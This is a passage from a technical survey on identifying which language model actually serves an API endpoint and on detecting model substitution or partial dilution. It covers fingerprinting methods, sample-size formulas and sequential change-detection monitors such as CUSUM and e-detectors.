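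AdaptPrint builds its probes from the target's replies. It first sends the target and every candidate model a question that suits the service, such as a Docker question for a Docker assistant. It then gives the candidates the opening of the target's reply to continue and compares their continuations with the rest of the reply. Last, it sends the target and the candidates a follow-up question about the reply. The long shared context reduces the effect of the hidden system prompt. The method also avoids many refusals: a filter for off-topic questions blocked 3 of its 54 opening questions, compared with 133 of 144 attempts with LLMmap's queries. AdaptPrint cost an average of about $0.04 per target.

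### Random sequences

In FLIPS, Richardeau and colleagues ask a model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and convert it to zeros and ones. Language models are poor at producing random sequences, and each departs from randomness in its own way. FLIPS describes a sequence by 57 statistics, more than half of them from a standard test suite for random number generators, and passes them to a classifier to identify the model. At each step, one word was usually much more likely than the other, so the sequence depends more on the model and its settings than on chance.

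The evaluation of FLIPS covered 237 configurations of 25 models, with different temperatures, system prompts and numerical precisions. With 32 sequences, FLIPS identified the exact configuration 77% of the time, while a version of LLMmap retrained for the task reached at most 33%. FLIPS almost always identified the right model, and most of its errors were in the system prompt or the precision. Thirty-two sequences of up to 500 tokens use far more tokens than 40 one-word answers, so FLIPS best suits testers who need to identify the configuration. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also uses random-generation requests and estimates how many an audit needs.

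### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, which is software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The user sees a series of actions instead of a single answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use these actions as a fingerprint. Their system, LIDAR, gives the agent three small repair tasks, each in two versions:

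- The agent fixes a bug, with or without an instruction to run the tests afterwards.
- The agent runs tests that work normally or fail the first time with a temporary error.
- The agent follows a written specification that agrees with the existing tests or contradicts one of them.

LIDAR extracts 272 features from the six runs, such as whether the agent checked its work after the last edit and whether it looked into an error before trying again. On the bug-fixing task, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and stopped, Kimi K2.7 read the file again, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. LIDAR identified the right model among 24 candidates 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. However, the tester must build a separate library for each harness, which took 90 runs per model in the experiments.

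A version of Gao and colleagues' Hamming MMD test did best among the older methods in this comparison, identifying the right model 67% to 81% of the time. In the AdaptPrint experiments, a version of the same test was right only 7.5% of the time, probably because the setup was different. Wang, Xie and colleagues collected the references through the same harness as the test answers and chose the model whose references were closest to those answers. Li and colleagues varied the system prompt, and their version of the test often gave many candidates the same score.

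### When the model is not in the library

New models appear constantly, so most libraries will be incomplete. Parikh has not tested how well the one-word method can reject an unknown model. AdaptPrint accepts its best candidate only if its similarity score exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. Raising the margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications. The rule may work badly when the library contains closely related models, because their scores could be high and nearly equal.

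FLIPS shows that an unknown configuration is hard to detect when it differs only slightly from a known one. The paper left 10% of the configurations out of the library. The method flagged 41% of the samples from these as unknown, but only 23% of its flags were correct. In nine cases out of ten, the nearest known configuration differed from the unknown one in a single setting.

LIDAR recognized unknown models better than LLMmap did, although the final test included only four of them. It wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of their samples as known models, while LLMmap accepted at least 90%. But LIDAR also failed to identify about a quarter of the samples from models in its library. Its final verdict on an endpoint's claim can be "supports", "contradicts" or "unknown", which is better than forcing every sample into a named category.

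### Asking the model its name

Asking a model what it is gives unreliable answers. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR-10.7B answered GPT-3, Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B answered DeepMind. Such mistakes often come from training on other models' outputs. Only one of the models they tested, an early Mistral 7B, correctly gave its exact version.

Cai and colleagues asked four models and their 8-bit versions identity questions, 500 times each. The answers revealed at most the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer with a system prompt. When the team used one to tell models from other developers that they were Llama, most of them identified themselves as Llama, with occasional exceptions.

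Identity questions can still provide evidence. "Who created you?" is one of LLMmap's more useful queries because even a wrong answer can be characteristic of a model. In the Llama 4 Maverick case, the name Gemma was some evidence because it matched the fingerprint and the bills, and because Maverick endpoints from two other providers gave the names Llama and Meta every time.

### Close relatives and derived models

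Fingerprints work best on models that differ a lot. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training texts from each version. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier reached about 98% accuracy on different models and about 80% on models of different sizes from the same series.

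The classifiers may have failed because they judged one text at a time. Quantization may leave differences that are too faint to detect in one text but detectable across many. From 32 random sequences, at temperature 1 and with no system prompt, FLIPS recognized 8-bit configurations 61% of the time and 4-bit ones 87% of the time. Parikh's method also has trouble telling related models apart. With all 96 questions, its only errors were confusions between models of the same family.

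A close match between two models' answers does not prove that one company built its model from another's, because similar training data or training on the same model's outputs could also make the models answer alike. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own, is an example. In Bruckner's data, its distance from Qwen3 235B is 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers. Parikh found independently that the two models are each other's nearest neighbors. This evidence makes a connection plausible, but Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5.

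A model doesn't always resemble the one it was derived from, either. AdaptPrint traced two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to their source in 8 of 12 trials. But in Bruckner's data, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which has a documented Llama base, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner also assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor and was right 59.5% of the time, well above the 18.4% expected by chance but too low to settle a dispute over where a model came from.

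## How many queries it takes to find a small or partial change

A few dozen answers are often enough to tell two models apart because most models differ a great deal. Detecting a slight change, or one that affects only some requests, can take hundreds or thousands. A tester can usually estimate the number beforehand and so avoid paying for a test that is unlikely to detect the change.

### The inverse-square rule

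Take one yes-or-no feature of an answer, such as whether it says "heads". Suppose a share $p_1$ of the reference model's answers have the feature and a share $p_2$ of the endpoint's do, and the tester collects $n$ answers from each side. The observed gap between the two shares averages $p_2 - p_1$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting $p_2 - p_1$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

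$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a move from 50% to 60% takes about 385 answers in each of the two samples being compared. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number needed, so a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per sample. A move from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000.

MMD and other complicated statistics have no formula this simple, but a tester can estimate their power by simulation, as Gao and colleagues did with deliberately altered models.

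### What changes the number

Using a more sensitive probe usually reduces the number of queries the most. In the border-input example, lowering the temperature cut the sample from about 25,000 answers per side to ten. Rare features also help, because they vary less from sample to sample. Detecting a rise from 1% to 6% takes only about 210 answers per side, fewer than detecting the same five-point rise from 50% to 55%.

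Another choice is whether to spend queries on new prompts or on repeats of the same ones. Suppose the tester sends $J$ prompts $K$ times to each side. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true gap from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of repeated answers to one prompt. The average gap then has variance

$$\frac{1}{J}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the term containing $K$. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Using ten times as many questions instead would have cut it to 4.2 points, and unlimited repeats could not have brought it below about 6.6. An MMD test still requires some repeats because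 it compares only answers to the same prompt.

The reference sample and the new sample don't need to be the same size. A tester who checks an endpoint often can collect a large reference sample once and reuse it. To detect the move from 50% to 55%, a tester with 5,000 reference answers needs about 920 new answers per check instead of 1,560. Even if the reference rate were known exactly, each check would still need about 780. With fewer than about 785 reference answers, no number of new answers is enough for 80% power.

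Testing many endpoints requires a stricter threshold for each test. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 31 endpoints at 5%, the Bonferroni correction sets the level of each test at 0.16%. Detecting the same five-point shift then takes roughly twice the sample, about 3,180 a side. The required sample grows slowly as more tests are added. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects for all 666 pairs of models. At 100 observations, this correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, so detecting a difference of 0.28 would take about three times the sample.

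### What a passed test rules out

Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the share of "heads" has moved from 50% to 55%, and runs a test with 250 answers per side. The test has 20% power against that change. A changed endpoint would pass 80% of the time and an unchanged one 95% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability of a change only from 50% to 46%. With 1,560 answers per side, a pass would lower it to 17%.

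*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examined earlier studies that sent language models the same request for brand recommendations five times. With five repeats, a single comparison using a standard rank test had a power of only 0.15 to 0.19 to detect what the paper classes as a large effect.

A tester who reports a pass should therefore also report the smallest change the test was likely to find. By convention, this is the change it would detect 80% of the time, or about 2.8 standard errors. With 250 answers on each side and a starting share of 50%, that is about 12 percentage points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against reading such a figure as a significance threshold, since a test can still find smaller effects. In this example, the test would detect a shift of about 9 points half the time.

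*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift when they pass between models, reports a null result. It observed an effect of 0.009, but with 172 comparisons it could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.033 or larger. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also make a large change to a small share of requests. Replacing the model on every request is substitution, and replacing it on only a fraction is dilution. Let $P$ be the true model's distribution over answers, $R$ the substitute's and $\varepsilon$ the fraction of requests that the substitute answers. The endpoint's distribution is then a mixture:

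$$Q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

Dilution is especially hard on tests that compare whole distributions. For every answer $y$, the gap $Q_\varepsilon(y) - P(y)$ is $\varepsilon$ times the gap under full substitution. MMD depends on the squares of such gaps, so

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2\, \text{MMD}(P, R)$$

If a substitute model gives 20% of the answers, the distance is one twenty-fifth of what full substitution would produce. Random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the sample size, so the tester needs about 25 times as many answers. A test that needs 250 answers per side to detect full substitution would need about 6,250.

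Cai and colleagues measured this loss of power by mixing answers from 8-bit and full-precision copies of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. They varied the 8-bit share from zero to 100% in 20-point steps. At 20%, the Hamming test's power had fallen to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. A 20% share may still be detectable in other settings, because 8-bit copies are unusually close to the original and the sample was small.

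### Counting tell-tale answers

Averages spread the evidence from a few odd answers over all the normal ones. The alternative is to look for tells, which are answers that the substitute gives fairly often and the true model rarely or never gives. Let $q$ be the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. If the true model never produces one, a single tell proves that something else answered, and the probability of seeing at least one in $m$ queries is

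$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon q)^m$$

If an endpoint sends 10% of queries to a substitute model, and half of the substitute's answers reveal the substitution, each query has a 5% chance of exposing it. A tester then needs 59 queries for a 95% chance of detection. If the endpoint sends only 1% of queries to the substitute, the tester needs 598, about ten times as many.

During Anthropic's 2025 routing error, a tester who could recognize half of the misrouted answers would have needed 748 queries when the error affected 0.8% of requests, but only 36 when it peaked at 16%.

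The arithmetic gets much worse if the true model also produces tells. Let $a$ be the share of its answers that are tells. The endpoint's overall rate is $a + \varepsilon(q-a)$, and the tester must now show that this rate is higher than $a$, which is the inverse-square problem again. For small $\varepsilon$, with a one-sided 5% false-positive rate and 95% power, the number of queries is approximately

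$$m \approx 10.8 \times \frac{a(1-a)}{\varepsilon^2 (q-a)^2}$$

The table compares the two cases, with $q = 0.5$ and 95% power in both:

| Dilution | True model never gives a tell | 5% of the true model's answers are tells |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 | About 55 |
| 10% | 59 | About 350 |
| 5% | 119 | About 1,220 |
| 1% | 598 | About 26,500 |

To use the column with the lower query counts, the tester also has to establish that the true model hardly ever produces a tell. An audit that raises an alarm at the first tell wrongly flags an honest endpoint with a probability of up to $ma$, where $m$ is the number of queries and $a$ is the probability that the true model produces a tell in one answer. To keep this below 5% over 59 queries, $a$ must be below 1 in 1,180. Establishing that bound with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 reference answers, even if none of them contains a tell. The 598-query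 audit would need about 36,000.

### Setting the budget in advance with IRIS

IRIS, short for Information-Rate Inspection from Strings, is an audit that estimates its own sample size. Yuewei Zhang, Zhi-Hai Zhang and Hanzhang Qin introduced it in July 2026 in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* Like FLIPS, it asks models for random numbers or strings, such as sixteen coin flips or eight digits. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, the tester collects answers from a trusted endpoint for the claimed model and from possible substitutes. A classifier trained on these answers estimates the probability that any new answer $y$ came from the claimed model, and IRIS turns this into a score:

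$$s(y) = -\log \hat P(\text{claimed model} \mid y)$$

The higher the score, the less the answer looks like the claimed model's.

If the tester suspects full substitution, IRIS averages the scores of $m$ answers. A pilot on labeled answers measures how well averages of one to four scores separate the claimed model from each candidate. The error, defined as one minus the ROC AUC, falls roughly exponentially with the number of queries, so IRIS fits a straight line to its logarithm:

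$$\log\big(1 - \text{AUC}(m)\big) \approx c - Im$$

Suppose the error is 20% with one query, 10% with two, 5% with three and 2.5% with four. The fitted line then predicts 1.25% with five and 0.6% with six, so a tester who wants an error below 1% plans for six queries. Because this extrapolation slightly underestimates the error, IRIS uses a conservative estimate of the slope $I$.

The pilot also shows where extra queries are most useful. In an experiment on 30 pairs of Qwen3 models, 73% of the pairs reached an AUC of 0.99 when every pair got nine queries. When the pairs that looked hardest got more queries and the total stayed the same, 87% reached it.

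To detect dilution, IRIS counts tells, which are answers whose scores exceed a threshold that few of the claimed model's own answers exceed. The tester chooses the smallest fraction worth detecting, and IRIS uses the measured values of $a$ and $q$ to calculate how many queries would detect it with the required power. IRIS fixes the probe, the threshold, the number of queries and the number of tells that will trigger an alarm before the tester queries the suspect endpoint. This prevents the tester from stopping as soon as the results look suspicious, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

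Suppose the plan allows 80 queries, with $a = 0.05$ and $q = 0.5$. An endpoint with no dilution would produce four tells on average and eight or more 4.7% of the time, so the alarm threshold is eight. The audit would detect 30% dilution 99% of the time, but 10% dilution only 49% of the time.

The same count gives an estimate of the diverted fraction. If $\hat f$ is the observed share of tells, solving the mixture formula for $\varepsilon$ gives

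$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\hat f - a}{q - a}$$

With 12 tells in 80 answers, $\hat f$ is 0.15 and the estimate is 22%. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 5% to 40%, even if $a$ and $q$ are known exactly. If the substitute is not in the library, $q$ is unknown, but setting it to its maximum of 1 gives an estimated lower bound, here 11%.

### How IRIS performed

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, which they mixed to imitate diluted endpoints. The 17 models form 272 ordered pairs of a claimed model and a substitute. The team reported results for the 218 pairs in which the substitute's tell rate exceeded the claimed model's by at least 15 percentage points. Each audit used 80 queries:

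| Dilution | Average power | Pairs with power of at least 95% | Average power if the substitute is not in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 31% | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 64% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 87% | 0.91 |

The last column covers 198 pairs. Detection works almost as well when the substitute is not in the library, because the score depends mainly on what is typical of the claimed model.

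Many of the 54 excluded pairs are closely related models that a provider might swap to cut costs, such as two sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. In others, the claimed model's random strings are not distinctive enough for another model's answer to stand out. Across all 272 pairs, IRIS reached 95% power at 30% dilution on only about half.

The false-positive rate averaged 1.7%. It was zero for most pairs, above 5% for 7.8% of them, and 56% for one. The highest rates occurred when the short sample used to measure the honest rate contained no tells, so later honest tells counted as evidence of dilution. An exact binomial test with a cautious upper bound on $a$ lowered the average to 0.65% and the worst case to 39%, but it also lowered average power at 30% dilution from 85% to 78%.

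These rates apply when the honest answers and the reference come from the same endpoint. In a separate comparison, a related classifier test found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight models. An IRIS alarm is therefore good evidence of a second model only if the reference comes from the claimed model served the same way as on the suspect endpoint.

The frozen budget is also less reliable than the theory implies. In a trial of the complete procedure at 30% dilution, the target was 90% power and the plans called for 112 queries on average. Actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the pairs for which IRIS could make a plan reached the target. Power fell short mainly because the team estimated the threshold, $a$ and $q$ from only about 33 answers per pair. Without far more answers at that stage, the budget is only a rough guide.

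The same caution applies to the paper's query budgets for quantized copies. The paper gives a budget of 72 queries for detecting a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 0.6B mixed into 10% of a 16-bit model's traffic, based on a tell rate of 42%. The formula behind that budget assumes that the true model never produces tells, but about 5% of its answers also counted as tells at the threshold used. Allowing for these raises the budget to about 490 queries. For the 4-billion-parameter version, where every answer from the 4-bit copy was a tell, the same correction raises the budget from 30 to about 100.

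All these calculations assume that the provider routes each request independently. Real gateways may send a run of requests to the same server, so 80 queries can contain much less information than 80 independent draws. In a simulation where Llama 3.1 8B answered 30% of the requests to GPT-4o mini, power fell from 1.00 with independent routing to 0.97 when requests were routed in blocks of about four, and to 0.77 with blocks of about 16. Spreading the queries over time and across sessions should recover some of the lost power.

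### Counting odd answers to ordinary prompts

Random strings are conspicuous, and few users ask for them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, applies the idea of tells to ordinary prompts, but the tester needs the claimed model's weights. The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy to measure how surprising it is. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability, and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the surprisal if the claimed model had chosen that token. The score of an answer is

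$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The claimed model's own answers should score around zero. An undisclosed temperature or system prompt tends to shift every score, so API-TAIL first finds the temperature that centers the whole batch's scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, it repeats the procedure on answers that the local copy generates under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8 27B, it raises an alarm when more than seven out of 200 score above 3.

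The team tested false alarms on 26 ordinary endpoints that it classed as honest, and the highest rate was 6.9%. To measure power, it mixed real API answers from cheaper or older models into answers from the claimed one. The table gives the power for Qwen3.8 27B with answers of up to 30 tokens:

| Substitute | 5% dilution, 200 requests | 5%, 400 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests | 25%, 200 requests |
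|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6 27B, was the hardest substitute to detect. Longer answers usually helped. Allowing up to 400 tokens raised power against it from 0.33 to 0.69 at 10% dilution and 200 requests. But when the Qwen3.6 answers came from the developer's own platform, power on long answers never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% dilution. For such a pair, the tester would need a different probe, because collecting more of the same answers barely helps.

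Mei and colleagues also ran the Hamming MMD test on short answers with 200 requests, and it never detected 10% dilution. They had set the threshold high enough to tolerate all the legitimate configurations, and the test compared only two answers per prompt from each side. In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, it still had no power against two substitutes at up to 25% dilution. By the mixture formula, 10% dilution reduces the MMD to a hundredth of its original value, so a test on 200 answers had little chance of detecting it.

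## Monitoring an endpoint over time

A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run hourly on an unchanged endpoint, should produce about 438 false alarms over a year's 8,760 runs. The first should come after 20 hours on average.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes each test more likely to miss a real change. To average one false alarm a year, an hourly test needs a false-positive rate of about 0.011%. A change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level would then go undetected 86% of the time. If the change shifts the measured quantity by only one standard error, the stricter test takes about 470 hours on average to raise an alarm. The combined results would provide enough evidence well before then, but each test uses only its own data. Change-point detection accumulates evidence across checks.

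### Time to a false alarm and time to detection

A monitor runs until it raises an alarm, so the number of observations $T$ is random and the tester needs new measures of error. The average run length (ARL), which is the average value of $T$ if the endpoint never changes, replaces the false-positive rate. The detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm, replaces power.

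A monitor that detects changes sooner usually also raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated example in which the average of a noisy measurement rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500. A monitor with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

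The delay depends on when the change comes and what the monitor has seen before it. The usual measure is the worst case, which goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. If the change comes after observation $\nu$, the worst average delay is

$$\sup_{\nu \ge 0}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\big]$$

The expectation averages over the observations after the change. The two suprema take the worst case over the time of the change and the data before it.

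### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known monitor, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It compares two distributions, $p_0$ for observations before the change and $p_1$ for those after it. Each observation contributes a log-likelihood ratio, $\ell(X) = \ln\,[p_1(X)/p_0(X)]$, which is positive if the observation is more likely under $p_1$. CUSUM keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

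$$W_n = \max\big(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\big), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold.

Suppose an endpoint has been answering a probe with a certain token half the time, and the tester wants to know if the frequency rises to 0.8. Each time the token appears, the total goes up by $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470$. Each time it does not, the total goes down by 0.916, because $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$. Eight observations might look like this:

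| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token appears | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.43 |

Without the floor at zero, a year of normal behavior would build up a large negative total that a real change would have to cancel before the monitor could react.

Setting the threshold at $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000, so false alarms come at least 1,000 observations apart on average. After the change, each observation adds $0.8 \times 0.470 - 0.2 \times 0.916 = 0.193$ on average, so detection takes about $6.91/0.193 \approx 36$ observations. The true ARL in this example is roughly 8,000, so a tester who calculates it directly could lower the threshold to 5 and still have an ARL of about 1,100, with a delay of about 24 observations.

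The average gain of 0.193 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, written $D(p_1 \| p_0)$. The delay is approximately

$$\frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D(p_1\|p_0)}$$

Making the guaranteed time between false alarms ten times as long therefore adds only 12 observations to the detection delay. Small changes take much longer to detect. A move from 0.5 to 0.55 takes about 1,380 observations, because it raises the detection statistic by only 0.005 per observation on average.

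Lorden proved that as the required ARL grows, the expression above becomes the shortest worst-case delay any monitor can achieve, and that CUSUM attains it. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any ARL. A pair of CUSUMs, one for each direction, would find the shift of one standard error in about 20 hours, compared with 470 hours for repeated testing with the same rate of false alarms.

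### When the new distribution is unknown

These results assume that the tester knows both distributions. A large reference sample gives a good estimate of $p_0$, but nobody knows in advance how an update will change the distribution. The CUSUM in the example rises on average only if the token's new frequency is above 0.66. If the frequency rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the total would still drift down, and if it fell to 0.2, the total would drift down faster than before the change.

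One solution is to search for the change that best explains the data. A generalized likelihood-ratio scan considers every possible starting point $k$ and every new distribution $p_\theta$ in some family, and uses the highest score:

$$\max_{k}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ln\frac{p_\theta(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}$$

The best-fitting new frequency for the token is its observed frequency. If the token appeared in 32 of the last 40 answers, that stretch scores $40 \times 0.193 = 7.7$. A search over so many explanations will find high scores by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than for CUSUM. The scan also has no simple update rule, and the computation grows with every observation. Testers therefore often search only a recent window, which limits how small a change they can find. A window of 100 answers is much too short to detect a change from 0.5 to 0.55 reliably.

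Testers usually can't compute the probabilities of whole answers, so they can't use a likelihood ratio. Xie and colleagues describe a monitor that uses MMD instead. It compares the latest block of $B$ observations with several blocks of the same size from the reference sample, averages the MMD estimates, and divides by their standard deviation. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. A formula gives the approximate ARL for each threshold, so the tester doesn't need to run long simulations. However, the monitor uses only the latest block of new observations, so it may never detect a slight change that lasts for months but is too small to notice in any single block.

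The alarm rule in the 2025 logprob study is also a windowed comparison. It does not require a model of the change, but the study gives no guaranteed average run length (ARL) for its threshold.

### Betting against "no change"

Monitors built on e-values can have guarantees under weaker assumptions. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The probability of an e-value of 20 or more under the null hypothesis is therefore at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the expected value would exceed 1.

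An e-value can be read as the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis. In the token example, each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.6 if the token appears and by 0.4 if it doesn't. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up. At a token frequency of 0.5, the average multiplier is $0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1$, so no betting strategy makes money on average. At 0.8, the average multiplier is 1.36.

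The gambler's money over time, $E_1, E_2, \dots$, is an e-process, which means that its expected value is at most 1 no matter what rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of ever getting rich in a fair game:

$$P\big(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } n\big) \le \alpha$$

A tester who bets against the null hypothesis and rejects it once their money reaches 20 times the starting stake has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if they check after every answer and stop whenever they like. Someone who instead recalculates an ordinary p-value after each answer and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

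A tester who already has p-values can convert them with a calibrator, a decreasing function $f$ that satisfies $\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp \le 1$. One example is $f(p) = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$:

| p-value | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 15.8 | 50 |

The conversion loses a good deal of evidence, since a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. It also makes the number of reshuffles in a permutation test more important. If a test uses 1,000 reshuffles and counts the real division as one more, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so a single comparison can't produce an e-value above 15.8. Without that extra count, the p-value could be zero, which would become an infinite e-value and trigger an alarm by itself.

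### From one test to a monitor

An e-process tests whether an endpoint has differed from the reference since monitoring began, but it is slow to detect a change that comes later. During 500 normal observations, the gambler in the example would typically go from one dollar to about $10^{-48}$ dollars. If the frequency then rose to 0.8, the gambler would need nearly 600 more observations to reach 20 dollars.

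Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every observation, each one a bet that the change begins there. If $L_n$ is the latest multiplier, the tester can track either the total money in all the games or the money in the best one:

$$M_n^{\text{SR}} = L_n\,\big(M_{n-1}^{\text{SR}} + 1\big), \qquad M_n^{\text{CU}} = L_n \max\big(M_{n-1}^{\text{CU}},\, 1\big)$$

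The first is a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical alternative to CUSUM, and the second is CUSUM without the logarithms. Both are e-detectors. By any stopping time $\tau$, the gambler has put in $\tau$ dollars and can't have made money on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $b$, then $M_T$ is at least $b$ at the alarm, and the average of $T$ must also be at least $b$. This bound on the ARL doesn't require the observations to be independent or follow a particular distribution, only that each multiplier averages at most 1, given everything that came before. With the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts version always raises an alarm no later than CUSUM, because the total is never less than its largest part. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the tester can't calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM.

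Unlike a sequential test, an e-detector that runs forever will usually raise a false alarm eventually. A tester can avoid this by giving successive games shrinking stakes that add up to one dollar. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $1/b$, but the monitor takes longer to detect changes that come later.

A monitor with a guaranteed ARL can still have a high chance of an early false alarm. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at once half the time, and otherwise after 1,999 observations, has an ARL of 1,000. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with threshold $b$ prevents this, because its probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations is at most $t/b$. With $b = 1000$, the probability of a false alarm in the first 50 observations is at most 5%. Ramdas also proves a converse, that any monitor is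 an e-detector with a threshold if it meets a slightly stronger version of this bound, in which the tester may choose the period while watching the data.

E-detectors also help when the new distribution is unknown, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. A tester who doesn't know whether the token will become more or less common can average one that bets on 0.8 and one that bets on 0.2. The e-detector with the right bet then has to reach 2,000 instead of 1,000, which raises the delay from 36 to about 39 observations. Taking the larger of the two would break the guarantee. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of bets a tester needs depends on the threshold and on how far apart the old and new distributions are.

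Shin and colleagues tried the method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games, assuming only that no game ended with a margin of more than 80 points. With the ARL set to 1,000 games, the monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues at Project VAIL combine several of these methods in Stability Monitor, a system that monitors commercial endpoints and publishes the results on a website called Stability Arena. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts, repeating each several times, for 800 requests in total. Each answer is a few tokens long. An embedding model converts each answer to a vector, and similar texts get nearby vectors. The 800 vectors, grouped by prompt, are the endpoint's fingerprint at that time.

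To compare two fingerprints, Leshin and colleagues use the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are random vectors from one distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

The formula resembles the one for MMD, with distances in place of similarities. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with the old answers to a prompt at 0 and 1 and the new ones at 3 and 4. Old and new answers are 3 apart on average, the two old answers are 1 apart, and so are the two new ones, so the estimate is $2 \times 3 - 1 - 1 = 4$. If the old answers were at 0 and 3 and the new ones at 1 and 4, the estimate would be −2.

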